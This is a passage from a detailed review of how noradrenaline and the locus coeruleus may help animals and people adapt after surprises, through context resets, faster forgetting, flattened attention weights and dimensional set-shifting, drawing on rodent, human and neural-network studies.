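An observer would measure a learning rate near 1 in the first case and near 0 in the second, even though the network stored the bag the same way both times.

In simulations with lasting changes, this network outperformed every version that moved its context by a fixed amount on each trial. It did almost as well as a version that Razmi and Nassar told exactly when the helicopter moved. But they had to tell the network whether surprises meant lasting changes or outliers. When surprises were outliers and the network used the rule for lasting changes, it did worse than one with fixed shifts. The model doesn't explain how an animal learns which kind of surprise to expect.

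The old associations are also easier to lose than the example suggests, because connections from unused clusters slowly decayed so that the network could reuse the ring. The network also could not recognise an earlier context when it came back. Razmi and Nassar suggest that a larger network could do without the decay, but recognising an old context would need an extra mechanism.

Li, Marble and colleagues, including Razmi and Nassar, tested the theory in people (*Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization*, 2026). Participants saw two coloured patches for a fifth of a second, reproduced both colours from memory and then predicted the next two. In one block, the typical colour occasionally jumped and stayed at its new value. In the other, it drifted slowly and an unrelated colour sometimes appeared. The researchers told participants which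 kind of block they were in.

Pupils widened more after colours that probably marked a jump or an outlier. Wider pupils went with more learning in the block with jumps and less in the block with outliers, as the theory predicts. When pupils widened more, people's reproductions of the colour they had just seen were also less biased towards the colour they had expected. A signal that only set the learning rate for the next prediction would not explain this, since the reproductions were of a colour already seen. More random responding would not explain it either, because it would scatter the reproductions without specifically reducing their bias towards the expected colour.

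The team had preregistered these predictions, which makes the result more convincing. In the electrical recordings, however, the early, frontal part of the P3 behaved as predicted, but the later part, which is strongest towards the back of the head, did not. The 2016 finding by Jepma and colleagues came from electrodes towards the back, so the two studies' results conflict on which part of the wave matters. Both studies also measured LC activity only indirectly.

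### Letting old evidence fade

*Locus Coeruleus tracking of prediction errors optimises cognitive flexibility* (Sales, Friston and colleagues, 2019) simulates a rat that forgets faster when surprised. The rat's behaviour follows active inference, a theory in which an agent keeps a model of how the world produces its observations, updates the model after each observation, and chooses actions that it expects to bring preferred outcomes or useful information.

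After each observation, the simulation compares the rat's beliefs about its past, present and future states with those it held one step earlier. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of beliefs is the state-action prediction error, which drives the simulated LC. Because beliefs about the future depend on what the rat plans to do, anything that overturns its plan produces a large error.

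That would explain why a familiar cue can trigger a burst. In one task, a "go" cue appeared on 10 per cent of trials and meant the rat could fetch a reward. A trained rat began each trial expecting no reward, so the cue changed its plan and the LC fired briefly. After the "go" and "no-go" cues swapped meanings, errors and LC firing both stayed high for many trials. A single signal thus produced both phasic and tonic activity.

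The LC then sets how fast the rat forgets. The rat stores its experience as counts, such as how often it has found a reward in one arm of a maze. On every trial it loses a fraction of the accumulated count, about 1/32 when errors are low and up to 1/2 when they are high. It can hold about 32 trials' worth of evidence at the slow rate, but only about two at the fast rate. If errors stay high, this forgetting flattens the rat's beliefs until no arm looks much better than another, and its choices become more varied as a by-product.

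Sales and colleagues tested this with simulated rats in a three-armed maze where one arm held a reward on 90 per cent of trials and the others on 10 per cent. A rat that always forgot quickly often abandoned the good arm after one failure, while a rat that always forgot slowly kept returning to an arm after it had stopped being the good one. A rat whose forgetting rate varied did at least as well as both when the good arm moved every 15 or every 50 trials, and better than both when it moved at random intervals. After the cue swap, it was the only one to regain its best performance within 300 trials.

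The model fits recordings less well when an expected reward fails to arrive. The omission changes the simulated rat's beliefs, so the simulated LC should fire, but Sales and colleagues acknowledge that recordings in a similar task found no response. In Su and colleagues' mice, some LC neurons did respond to missing water, but their response did not depend on how much the mouse had expected it. The model also handles outliers poorly, because one large error makes the simulated rat forget faster even if nothing has changed, and the rat has no old context to return to.

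### A flattened energy landscape

A reset might also happen within a few seconds, when a picture suddenly looks like something else. Wainstein and colleagues, whose networks switched earlier when uncertainty raised their gain, also showed 35 people line drawings that gradually morphed from one object into another, such as a plane into a shark. People pressed one button while they saw the first object and another once they saw the second. The drawings changed evenly, but people tended to see the new object all at once.

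Pupils began to widen about three images before the reported switch and were widest when it happened. They also widened more when the switch came early. This fits the idea that noradrenaline speeds up switching, but an early switch might also be more arousing.

The networks show how high gain could speed up a switch without adding noise. During training, they formed two competing groups of units, one for each input, and inhibitory units that could suppress each group. When the inputs were nearly equal and gain was high, the network's stable state gave way to large oscillations, which silenced the dominant group and boosted the other. Removing the inhibitory units that suppressed the initially dominant group made switches much slower.

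Wainstein and colleagues describe gain as flattening an energy landscape. The state of the brain is like a ball on hilly ground. One valley is "plane", another is "shark", and the ball needs a push to get over the ridge between them. On flatter ground the ridge is lower, so a smaller push is enough.

The "energy" here is a statistic, not a measure of how much fuel the brain uses. The researchers measured how far activity moved over a short interval and defined the energy of a movement as ln(1/P), where P is its probability. A large movement that happens 1 per cent of the time has an energy of 4.6, and one that happens 10 per cent of the time has an energy of 2.3. A flatter landscape therefore means large changes in activity have become more common.

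Based on the networks, Wainstein and colleagues expected brain activity to change fastest, and its energy landscape to be flattest, around a perceptual switch. They found both patterns in brain scans of 17 other people doing a similar task. The match is encouraging, but by their definition of energy, a flatter landscape at a switch is almost the same thing as brain activity changing a lot when perception does. Because the pupil measurements came from different people, the study also can't show whether people with wider pupils had flatter landscapes.

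Reviewers of Wainstein and colleagues' paper pointed out that only the simulations show gain causing a switch. In people, the effects might reflect attention, or the detection of any event that matters for the task. Zhang and Brascamp (2024) give some support to this concern in *Perceptual switches during structure-from-motion do not elicit pupil response*. They found no pupil response to perceptual switches in an ambiguous moving display, and note that people in earlier studies had to report their switches. Wainstein and colleagues had people press a button for every image, which controls for the button press but not for the importance of the switch.

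### Scattered choices or one clean switch

A reset is hard to tell from added randomness when there are only two options, because an animal that gives up one can only take the other. A third option helps, but the first few choices after a change may still look alike, because an animal that has just dropped its old beliefs has no reason to favour any option and so also samples widely. The two accounts differ more clearly in what the animal does after its first win.

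Suppose an agent faces three slot machines whose payouts have changed. Its estimate for the old favourite has fallen to 0.41, and its estimates for the other two are still 0.2, although one of them is now the best. If surprise lowers β to 1 and leaves the learning rate at 0.1, the agent has a 31 per cent chance of picking the best machine before its first win there and a 33 per cent chance afterwards. If surprise instead resets all three estimates to 0.5 and raises the learning rate to 0.55, with β still at 5, the first win raises that chance from 33 to 66 per cent. An animal whose choices stay scattered after it has found the reward would therefore be evidence for added randomness, while one that quickly settles on the rewarded option would be evidence for a reset.

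Outliers and a return to the old rule can separate the different kinds of reset.

| What surprise does | After the first win on a new option | After a single outlier | When the old rule returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes choices more random | Choices stay scattered while the signal lasts | Choices scatter for a while | Little faster than learning a new rule |
| Raises the learning rate | Quick commitment | Large, mistaken change of belief | No faster than learning a new rule |
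| Speeds up forgetting | Quick commitment | Loss of some useful evidence | Slow, because the old evidence has faded |
| Activates a new context | Quick commitment | Immediate return to the old choice | Fast, if the animal recognises the old context |

An animal can lose much more of the evidence for an old rule if that evidence fades than if it is set aside. In the scheme of Sales and colleagues, ten trials at the fastest forgetting rate would reduce 32 trials' worth of evidence to 0.03, while ten at the slowest would leave 23. An animal that had stored the old rule in a separate context would keep nearly all of the evidence. But a fast return to the old rule would not by itself show that noradrenaline had protected the memory, since an animal could also learn that two rules keep alternating.

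Existing experiments were not designed to make these comparisons. Kabanova and colleagues made rats perseverate by lowering noradrenaline in the anterior cingulate cortex, but the rats may have either explored too little or failed to drop the old map. Most of them found all the new locations on the first trial and then gradually became more efficient. Finding the food was apparently not the main difficulty, which slightly favours the second explanation.

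Tervo and colleagues found that extra noradrenaline in the same region made it easier for rodents to choose at random, a result that is also open to both readings. Jepma and colleagues describe the LC input as suppressing strategies based on a model of the task. If the animals had lost their model, they would choose at random without any change in β. Researchers could test this by stopping the stimulation and bringing back an opponent that the animals had already learned to beat. Animals that had only become noisier should win again at once, while those whose model had faded would have to relearn the winning pattern. Animals that had set their model aside might also recover quickly, so this test would distinguish noise from forgetting but not from a change of context.

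## Shifting attention to another stimulus dimension

Either added randomness or a reset can let an animal adapt to a reversal, because the features it already attends to still predict reward. After an extradimensional shift, those features no longer predict reward, and the animal has to start learning from a kind of feature it had been ignoring.

### Why random digging does not help

At the last stage of the digging task, a mouse digs in bowls of coarse or fine shavings scented with turmeric or cloves. The food is always in the turmeric bowl. The experimenters pair scents with shavings at random, so the food is now in coarse shavings half the time and in fine shavings the other half.

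Suppose the mouse still values only the digging medium. Its estimates for coarse and fine shavings both settle at about 0.5, and whichever bowl it picks has a 50 per cent chance of holding food, whatever the inverse temperature β. The mouse could dig correctly six times in a row only by luck, which would take 126 trials on average, whereas Nigro and colleagues' mice needed 17.

Surprise doesn't fade in this mouse either, because every dig produces a prediction error of about +0.5 or −0.5. If large errors lowered β, the mouse would dig at random indefinitely. It might also start treating the failures as expected uncertainty, as if the bowls were unreliable, and stop looking for a new rule.

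The mouse only has to swap two estimates it already keeps after a reversal, but no pair of estimates for the media will work after an extradimensional shift. In *Prefrontal Cortex and Dynamic Categorization Tasks*, O'Reilly, Noelle and colleagues (2002) point out that an extradimensional shift is a shift at the level of features but a reversal at the level of dimensions, because the relevant and ignored dimensions swap roles.

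The mouse already has the evidence it needs, because every dig provides evidence about odour, whichever bowl it chooses. Even if it always digs in coarse shavings, about half of those bowls smell of turmeric, and those are the ones with food. An agent facing two slot machines, by contrast, could learn about the neglected machine only by playing it. The mouse has to change which features it learns from.

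### Weights that count twice

An agent that learned equally about every feature would find the extradimensional shift no harder than the intradimensional one. Talwar, Cormack and colleagues (2024) compared such an agent with 731 people, and then with another 762, in *A hierarchical reinforcement learning model explains individual differences in attentional set shifting*. Participants chose between two patterns, each combining a line figure with a coloured shape. One dimension stayed relevant for seven stages, and then the other became relevant. People failed a stage if they went 50 trials without six correct choices in a row.

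The agent valued each pattern by adding up the values of its features. All new features started at zero, so the agent made the same number of errors on both kinds of shift, but people did not. The vast majority of people made fewer than five errors on the early stages, but their performance varied much more at the extradimensional shift, where many failed. They must have carried over something they had learned about the old dimension to stimuli they had never seen.

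Attention weights can explain this. In the usual formulas, w(d) is the weight of dimension d, and v(d) is the value of the feature that the chosen option has on that dimension:

V = Σ w(d) v(d)

v(d) ← v(d) + α w(d) (r − V)

The first formula gives the option's total value, and the second updates each feature's value after the outcome. The weight therefore affects both choice and learning.

Suppose the mouse gives the medium a weight of 0.9 and odour a weight of 0.1, with a learning rate of 0.5 and all new features starting at a value of zero. It digs in coarse shavings scented with turmeric and finds food. The prediction error is 1, so the value of coarse shavings rises to 0.45 but that of turmeric rises only to 0.05. In the mouse's next choice, coarse shavings add 0.405 to a bowl's value, 81 times the 0.005 that turmeric adds. If the next trial offers coarse shavings with cloves or fine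 shavings with turmeric, a mouse with β = 5 will wrongly pick the coarse shavings 88 per cent of the time.

### Evidence that the weights are real

*Reinforcement learning in multidimensional environments relies on attention mechanisms* (Niv, Daniel and colleagues, 2015) linked a network of frontal and parietal brain regions to the selection of dimensions that matter in a task. *Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments* (Leong, Radulescu and colleagues, 2017) then measured attention directly, by tracking where 25 participants looked and using brain scans to estimate how strongly they were processing each dimension. Participants chose among three stimuli, each made up of a face, a landmark and a tool, which were the three dimensions. One feature, such as a wrench, brought a 75 per cent chance of reward, while the others on its dimension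 brought 25 per cent.

They then compared four models, which applied the measured attention to choice, learning, both or neither. The model that applied it to both predicted choices best for 21 of the 25 people. Learning also affected attention, as people tended to attend to the dimension containing the feature they had learned to value most.

This is good evidence for the two formulas, but it doesn't show that surprise changes the weights. The relevant dimension changed every 25 trials, and a message announced each new game, so participants never had to detect a change. The relevant dimension was also chosen afresh each time, so they had little reason to form a lasting habit of attending to one dimension.

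*Animal Learning in a Multidimensional Discrimination Task* (Aluisi, Rubinchik and Morris, 2018) partly fills this gap. Rats learned to choose between the arms of a plus-shaped maze, which had different odours and coloured lights. One group learned an odour rule first and the other a colour rule, and both later had to switch dimensions. The table shows the average number of days they took to choose correctly on 75 per cent of trials.

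| Rule | Days when learned first | Days after an extradimensional shift |
|---|---|---|
| Odour | 4.3 | 9.6 |
| Light colour | 8.5 | 12.6 |

Rats took four or five days longer to learn each rule after a shift than untrained rats did, so the delay can't be due to one dimension being harder to perceive. Four of the 18 rats never reached the criterion after their shift. When the odour-first group instead moved to a new pair of odours, they needed only 1.7 days.

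Aluisi and colleagues also estimated the rats' weights from their choices. Early after the extradimensional shift, the old dimension still had the higher weight, as the theory predicts. In the odour-first group the gap later narrowed, but the weight on colour never exceeded the weight on odour, even though most of these rats learned the colour rule. A rat can apparently solve the task before its attention has fully shifted, or else the fitted weights are only a rough guide to attention.

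### What moves the weights

In the model that Talwar and colleagues preferred, prediction errors change the weights as well as the feature values. With two dimensions, the two weights add up to 1, and the model adjusts a hidden number that sets the balance between them. In the digging task, its adjustment towards the medium after each outcome would be proportional to

(r − V) × [v(medium) − v(odour)] × w(1 − w)

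where w is the weight on the medium. If a bowl turns out better than expected, attention moves towards whichever of its features had the higher value. If it turns out worse, attention moves away from that feature's dimension. Attention therefore follows predictive success. It can't move on the first trial with new materials, because every feature value is still zero and neither dimension has predicted anything.

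The last term makes a strong habit slow to change. It is 0.25 when the weights are equal, 0.09 when w is 0.9 and 0.01 when w is 0.99. A mouse that has learned to attend almost entirely to the medium will therefore take much longer to shift than one with a mild preference.

In simulations using each person's fitted settings, the errors that the agent with weights made at the extradimensional shift correlated with people's actual errors at 0.88, compared with 0.46 for the agent without weights. Some agreement is expected when a model is fitted to the same choices, but both agents were fitted this way.

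People who struggled with the shift started with a stronger bias towards the first dimension, learned more slowly and chose more randomly than those who made few errors. If random choice helped people find the new dimension, those who struggled should have chosen less randomly. But this is only a correlation, and people may choose erratically because they never find the rule.

### Card sorting with separate rates for reward and punishment

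Card sorting is simpler because there is no need to learn which colour or shape is good. The participant only has to find out which dimension to match. The sequential-learning model, which Bishara and colleagues published in 2010, therefore keeps attention weights but no feature values. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, give its equations, in which every weight changes after each card as follows:

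new weight = (1 − rate) × old weight + rate × feedback signal

After a correct match, the signal is 1 for the dimension the participant used and 0 for the others. After a wrong match, it is 0 for that dimension, and the signals for the others add up to 1. The model has separate rates for reward and punishment. Namazova and colleagues fitted a single pair of rates to a large group of students and got 0.967 for reward and 0.656 for punishment.

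Suppose colour has a weight of 0.9 and shape and number have weights of 0.05 each when the rule changes to shape. One wrong match by colour cuts colour's weight to 0.31 and raises the other two to about 0.345. If the participant then tries shape and is correct, shape's weight rises to 0.98. With a punishment rate of 0.1, the first error would have left colour at 0.81, and the participant would probably have kept sorting by colour.

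The model thus switches dimensions quickly without a separate surprise signal. Because the feedback is reliable and each card matches a key card on at most one dimension, a single error rules out a dimension. In the digging task, by contrast, a failure could mean that the medium was wrong, the odour was wrong or the relevant dimension had changed.

*Parallel model-based and model-free reinforcement learning for card sorting performance* (Steinke, Lange and Kopp, 2020) found that attention doesn't fully explain how people sort the cards. The 375 students in the analysis completed a computerised test with up to 41 rule changes. They made fewer perseverative errors when making one would have meant pressing the key that had just been wrong. A model that learned only about colour, shape and number couldn't reproduce this, but models that also learned about the keys could, and they predicted most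 participants' choices best. A drug that reduces perseverative errors could therefore work by making people avoid a punished movement, without affecting how they shift attention between dimensions.

### Remembering which dimension was informative

A learner could also calculate its weights from memory at each choice. Malloy, Seow and Gonzalez (2025), in *Modeling Attention during Dimensional Shifts with Counterfactual and Delayed Feedback*, simulated an agent that stores its past choices and outcomes and weights each dimension based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the reward. They compared it with an agent that adjusts its weights from prediction errors, and with versions of both that had no learned weights.

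The rule changed halfway through 100 trials. Agents received one of three kinds of feedback: the result of each choice immediately, the total of ten results after every tenth choice, or their own result plus the results the rejected options would have given. With immediate feedback, only the agent using mutual information initially did worse after an extradimensional shift than after an intradimensional one, as people do. It also had the best final performance after the extradimensional shift. Seeing the rejected options' results helped this agent after an intradimensional shift but made its performance drop more than the other agents' after an extradimensional one.

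A mouse that learned the contents of both bowls on every trial would have a similar problem. If it remembered 50 trials in which the medium determined where the food was, followed by ten trials with new materials in which odour did, the medium would still provide 0.83 bits of information about the food's location and odour only 0.17. The two would become equally informative only after another 40 trials with odour as the cue. Feedback about both bowls strengthens the old evidence as well as the new, so this mouse would benefit from a signal that made it discount evidence from before the change.

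Malloy and colleagues conclude that mutual information may explain human attention better than prediction errors do. Their published error rule moves each weight towards the reward just received. Every option has a feature on every dimension, so if each dimension has a single weight, all the weights change together and the rule cannot single out one dimension. The result may therefore be evidence against only that rule. The model from Talwar and colleagues also learns from prediction errors, and it reproduces the difference between the two shifts. The 2025 study included no human participants, so its predictions about delayed feedback and rejected options still need testing.

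### Flattening the attention weights

None of these models has a noradrenaline signal, but they suggest where one could act. It could make attention more even by raising each attention weight to a power below 1 and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For example, taking square roots turns weights of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.949 and 0.316, which become 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling.

This changes what the mouse learns from its first find. Because the weight counts twice, odour's influence on choice grows in proportion to its squared weight, which rises from 0.01 to 0.0625. For the same prediction error, the mouse learns to use odour about six times as fast. Coarse shavings then count nine times as much as turmeric, down from 81 times. Attention also becomes easier to shift, because w(1 − w) in the rule that updates the weights roughly doubles, from 0.09 to 0.19. Lowering β would have neither effect,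 because it weakens the influence of shavings and odour by the same factor.

However, flattening the weights makes irrelevant features interfere more. If the shift had been intradimensional and coarse shavings had predicted the food, the mouse with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would have chosen correctly 88 per cent of the time on the next conflicting trial. With the flattened weights, that would have fallen to 78 per cent, because the mouse would have partly credited turmeric with predicting the food.

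This gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose one dimension has a weight of 0.9 and nine others share the remaining 0.1 equally. Taking square roots and renormalizing leaves the first with 0.5 and spreads the other 0.5 over the nine, most of which are still irrelevant. The animal then has many more features to learn about, and accidental pairings with reward can mislead it.

Keeping attention narrow has also helped artificial agents. *Generalized attention-weighted reinforcement learning* (Bramlage and Cortese, 2021) extended the weighted-value formula to neural networks that played three Atari games. Networks with learned attention coped better with irrelevant features than the other designs tested. The strongest version could also combine features, for instance by making an object's speed matter only when the object was approaching. A signal that flattened attention in such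 a network could therefore disrupt useful combinations as well as outdated habits.

The sequential-learning model of card sorting contains a setting of this kind. It raises the attention weights to a power before each choice. The fitted power was 0.41, which flattens the weights slightly more than a square root would. But the power stays the same throughout the test and affects only choice. The ideas that it falls after surprising outcomes, that it also affects learning, and that noradrenaline controls it are inferences from the model.

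### Searching among rules

Surprise could instead make an animal try different rules. A mouse exploring this way might choose the bowl with turmeric for several trials, then switch to the one with coarse shavings, whereas a mouse with a low β would choose at random on every trial.

Suppose a mouse considers four rules: always dig in coarse shavings, fine shavings, turmeric or cloves. It follows one rule until it fails, then picks again at random from all four. It would reach six correct digs in a row after about 11 trials on average, compared with 126 for random digging. Adding two more rules, for the left and right bowls, would raise the average only to 14. This strategy works well because the correct rule never fails. If the correct bowl were sometimes empty, the mouse would need to tolerate some failures before giving up on a rule.

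O'Reilly and colleagues built a neural network that searches in roughly this way. One of its layers represents the stimuli and can keep only two units active at once, so the features the network has learned to use suppress the rest. Two prefrontal layers support particular parts of that layer, one with units for individual features and the other with one unit for each dimension.

When the network makes an error after a run of successes, a drop in a simulated dopamine signal clears the prefrontal activity. Random noise then activates another unit, which directs attention to its feature or dimension. If that leads to reward, a rise in dopamine stabilises the new activity, and if it leads to more errors, the activity clears again. In one run, during an extradimensional shift from shapes to lines, the network went back to shapes and failed again before settling on lines.

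The model was meant to explain an experiment on marmosets by Dias and colleagues. Removing the network's dimension layer impaired extradimensional shifts, and removing its feature layer impaired reversals. Neither removal affected intradimensional shifts. Damage to the lateral and orbital parts of the marmosets' frontal cortex, respectively, had produced the same pattern. The network also predicted that if the relevant dimension changed but the stimuli stayed the same, only damage to the dimension layer would have an effect. Dias and colleagues had not tested this.

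This shows that clearing and replacing an attended dimension can solve the shift, but it is weak evidence for the role of noradrenaline. The signal is a signed reward error carried by dopamine, so an unexpectedly good outcome would not clear anything. The researchers also built the two dimensions into the network by hand, which left very few alternatives to search, whereas an animal has to discover which dimensions exist.

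Yu and Dayan's model comes closer to a noradrenaline version. Its arrow colours work like dimensions, and a mismatch while NE was high made it abandon one colour and later adopt another. But the model was given the meaning of every arrow in advance, whereas a mouse that switches to odour still has to learn whether turmeric or cloves predicts reward. Neither study built a model in which noradrenaline drives this kind of search while the animal also learns the new features.

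### Learning again from ignored features

Surprise could also change how the mouse learns without changing the weights it uses for choice. The mouse would still choose mainly by the medium, but it would give odour and medium equal credit for each outcome. If the choice weights were 0.9 for the medium and 0.1 for odour, and the learning weights were 0.5 each, odour's influence on choice would grow five times as fast as before, almost as fast as with the flattened weights.

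To shift attention, the surprise signal has to change how the learner divides credit between the dimensions. Raising the general learning rate α would speed up learning about the medium and the odour by the same factor, so the first find would still favour the shavings by 81 to 1.

There is some evidence that people can separate attention during choice from attention during learning. Leong and colleagues compared where participants looked before a choice with where they looked during the outcome. The two were only moderately correlated (0.56), though the correlation grew as participants worked out the relevant dimension. A model with separate attention weights for choice and learning predicted their decisions slightly better than a model with a single set. The researchers connect this to two older theories, one in which animals attend to the features that best predict reward and another in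 which they attend to the features they are most uncertain about. An animal could do the first when choosing and the second when learning.

Some working models, such as the one for predicting missiles, already raise the general learning rate in response to surprise. That a version could selectively restore learning about an ignored dimension is only an inference from these results.

### Noradrenaline and the spread of associations

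A drug experiment suggests how noradrenaline might broaden learning in people. In *Noradrenaline causes a spread of association in the hippocampal cognitive map*, Koolschijn, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) gave 22 volunteers atomoxetine, which raises noradrenaline, and another 22 a placebo. The volunteers then learned which pictures of birds went together. Each bird had two partners, so the pairs formed a ring, and each pair appeared in its own room. The volunteers didn't need to remember the rooms for the task, and the researchers didn't tell them about the ring.

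Four days later, when the drug had worn off, the two groups remembered the pairs equally well. They were also equally poor at remembering the rooms, with errors on 74 per cent of trials on average, but they made different kinds of errors. If birds 1 and 2 had appeared in room A and birds 2 and 3 in room B, people who had taken atomoxetine were more likely to place bird 1 in room B than in the room of a pair further round the ring. They had linked things that never appeared together but had both appeared with the same bird.

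The researchers propose that noradrenaline reduces inhibition during learning, which lets activity spread from one memory to its neighbours and link them. Consistent with this, the drug group had lower levels of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory chemical, in a visual region. A simulated network formed similar links when it learned with less inhibition.

The brain scans give more limited support. Soon after learning, the drug group showed signs of overlapping representations of neighbouring birds in the hippocampus and an adjoining region, while the placebo group did not. The groups did not differ significantly across those regions combined, though a follow-up test found a difference in the right hippocampus.

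If noradrenaline broadens associations in this way, it could help a mouse connect food with an odour it had been ignoring. It could also cause the interference that comes with flatter attention, since the volunteers' extra associations were mistakes. But the experiment had no rule change or shift between dimensions, so it can't show that broader associations would help anyone find a new rule.

The drug group did not remember the rooms better, which counts against the simplest version of the idea, that noradrenaline reopens learning about ignored features. The rooms were the closest thing in the task to an ignored dimension, because people saw them on every trial without needing them. Atomoxetine also raised noradrenaline throughout the learning session, whereas a surprise signal would raise it only after unexpected outcomes and could limit the false associations to those moments.

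## Set-shifting with the locus coeruleus silenced or boosted

To find out whether set-shifting depends on noradrenaline, researchers have silenced or stimulated the LC in animals that had to change rules. In the most detailed of these experiments, Nigro and colleagues gave mice an engineered receptor only in the cells that make noradrenaline. The drug CNO quietens these cells by binding to the receptor. Most of the control mice received CNO but lacked the receptor, so the drug's side effects should have been the same in both groups.

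In one version, the researchers injected CNO into the body, which silenced the whole LC. In another, they infused it through thin tubes into the medial prefrontal cortex, where it could act on LC axon terminals but not on the cell bodies. The table shows how many trials the mice needed for the extradimensional shift. The same five silenced mice appear in the first two rows.

| What the researchers silenced | Mice (control, silenced) | Trials, control | Trials, silenced |
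|---|---|---|---|
| Whole LC | 4, 5 | 14 | 25 |
| Whole LC, compared with mice that had the receptor but received saline | 4, 5 | 17 | 25 |
| LC terminals in the medial prefrontal cortex | 7, 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Whole LC, in mice carrying a miniature microscope | 4, 4 | 14 | 20 |

Each count includes the final run of six correct digs. Without those six, silencing the whole LC raised the count from 8 to 19, and silencing the prefrontal terminals raised it from 10 to 18. The groups were small, and Nigro and colleagues found only a marginal effect in the mice with microscopes (p = 0.05), but the effect went the same way in every comparison. The silenced mice could still learn, since random digging would have taken far longer to produce six correct digs in a row.

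The terminal experiment is the most informative because it links the deficit to LC input to one region. Drowsiness probably does not explain the deficit, because the silenced mice moved and responded about as fast as the others. However, Nigro and colleagues accept a reviewer's point that they did not confirm a drop in noradrenaline release. LC neurons also release dopamine and neuropeptides, so losing one of these could have contributed.

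The mice received CNO straight after the intradimensional shift and an hour before the extradimensional one. They did all the earlier stages with a working LC, so we can't tell from this experiment whether silencing would have slowed those stages too. If silencing slows the learning of any new rule, that alone would raise the extradimensional count. CNO acts for at least four to six hours and the mice finished all five stages in three or four, so a dose given before an earlier stage would still be active during the later ones. Separate groups could receive it before different stages.

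The drug is long-acting and suppressed the LC throughout the shift, so the result also doesn't show whether the mice needed bursts of noradrenaline after unexpected outcomes or just a steady supply. Silencing the LC only around each outcome, as Breton-Provencher and colleagues did when the outcome was an air puff, could separate the two.

There was also a dispute about whether the task measured set-shifting. If it did, healthy mice should find the extradimensional shift harder than the intradimensional one. An earlier version of the paper left out several sessions without saying so. Nigro and colleagues had told reviewers that mice took longer over the intradimensional shift in these sessions, so leaving them out would exaggerate the difference. With every session restored, the 19 control mice still needed more trials for the extradimensional shift (15) than for the intradimensional one (11),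 but the gap was smaller than in the earlier version (16 and 10).

### Prefrontal neurons without the LC

Nigro and colleagues used the microscopes to follow 593 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex of four control mice and 432 in four silenced mice. They counted a neuron as responsive if its activity in the five seconds before a dig differed between correct and incorrect digs, between digs that followed a success and those that followed a failure, or between the early, error-filled part of the stage and the final run of correct digs.

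With the LC silenced, 40 per cent of the neurons were responsive, compared with 27 per cent in control mice. The responsive neurons were also more broadly tuned, as 32 per cent of them passed more than one of the tests, up from 20 per cent. The frequency and size of the neurons' signals stayed the same, so their overall activity did not increase.

These percentages should be treated with some caution. Three tests, each with a 5 per cent false-positive rate, would make about 14 per cent of neurons look responsive even if none were. Silenced mice also took more trials, which makes small differences easier to detect, and one mouse supplied 240 of the 432 neurons in that group. Part of the increase could come from these features of the data.

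In silenced mice, single neurons became less selective, and the population's activity changed less during the shift. Nigro and colleagues reduced this activity to a few components and compared the early trials with the final correct ones. In control mice, the two patterns had a correlation of only 0.15, so prefrontal activity looked quite different once the mouse was following the new rule. In silenced mice, the correlation was 0.95, so the patterns were almost the same. A statistical model classified trials as early or late in the stage from neural activity with 89 per cent accuracy in control mice and 75 per cent in silenced mice. The small p-values for these comparisons come from repeatedly resampling the same eight animals, so they are a poor guide to how well the result would hold in other animals.

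When the LC was silenced, imaging showed that prefrontal neurons responded to more things and that the population did not move to a clearly different pattern. If noradrenaline worked by broadening or randomising activity, removing it should have made the neurons' responses narrower and more orderly. The results fit better with a reset, in which LC input helps a network leave one pattern and settle into another.

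However, the analysis counts a neuron that responds to both the last outcome and the next choice as broadly tuned, which doesn't show how much attention the mouse gives to odour or medium. The silenced mice also reached six correct digs in a row, even though their prefrontal activity had barely changed. Either another brain region can support the new rule, or the analysis missed the relevant prefrontal activity. The recordings cover only the extradimensional shift, so similar changes might occur whenever a silenced mouse learns something new.

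Nigro and colleagues suggest that without noradrenaline, inhibitory neurons in the prefrontal cortex become less active and let noisy activity through. Koolschijn and colleagues propose nearly the opposite, that extra noradrenaline reduces inhibition. Both could be right if inhibition is strongest at a moderate level of noradrenaline, or if brain regions respond to it differently, but neither experiment tested these possibilities.

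### The earlier stages

Janitzky, Lippert and colleagues (2015), in *Optogenetic silencing of locus coeruleus activity in mice impairs cognitive flexibility*, silenced the LC at every stage of a digging task. They put a light-sensitive protein into the LC of 14 mice, on only one side of the brain to avoid strong effects on arousal. Seven mice received yellow light, which silences neurons carrying the protein, and seven received red light, which has little effect on the protein. The light was on for up to a minute in each trial. The mice did one stage a day for 12 days, including seven intradimensional shifts in a row to build a strong habit of attending to odour before digging material became the relevant dimension.

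The silenced mice needed 15.6 trials for the extradimensional shift, compared with 10.3 in the control group. They also learned the first discrimination and the first reversal more slowly, but not the intradimensional shifts or a later reversal. The extradimensional shift was from odour to digging material, while Nigro and colleagues' mice shifted from material to odour, so the deficit is not specific to learning about odours.

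The evidence for a selective effect is weaker than this pattern suggests. Janitzky and colleagues classed the first discrimination, the first reversal and the extradimensional shift as stages that rely strongly on flexibility. Silencing raised the average number of trials from 12.2 to 18.3 in these stages, but only from 10.6 to 12 in the rest. Their grouping is odd because it treats a mouse's first discrimination as a stronger test of flexibility than its second reversal. A direct test of whether silencing affected some stages more than others was also not significant (p = 0.07).

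If the slower first discrimination is real, it matters for the theory because the mice had no old rule to abandon at that point. The LC may help whenever an animal has to work out what kind of feature predicts reward. This would include extradimensional shifts, while intradimensional shifts would depend less on the LC because the animal already knows which kind of feature matters.

Permanent damage has a more selective effect on the stages of the task. In one experiment on rats, researchers used a toxin to destroy fibres that carry noradrenaline from the LC to the cortex. The medial prefrontal cortex lost about 70 per cent of its noradrenaline but no significant amount of dopamine or serotonin. The rats took longer to learn the extradimensional shift but learned reversals and all the other discriminations normally.

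More local damage has a similar effect. *Noradrenergic, but not cholinergic, deafferentation of prefrontal cortex impairs attentional set-shifting* (McGaughy, Ross and Eichenbaum, 2008) reports that removing the noradrenaline input to the medial prefrontal cortex of rats impaired set-shifting, but removing the acetylcholine input did not. *Atomoxetine reverses attentional deficits produced by noradrenergic deafferentation of medial prefrontal cortex* (Newman, Darling and McGaughy, 2008) repeated the noradrenaline lesion and again found that it slowed extradimensional shifts but not reversals or other discriminations.

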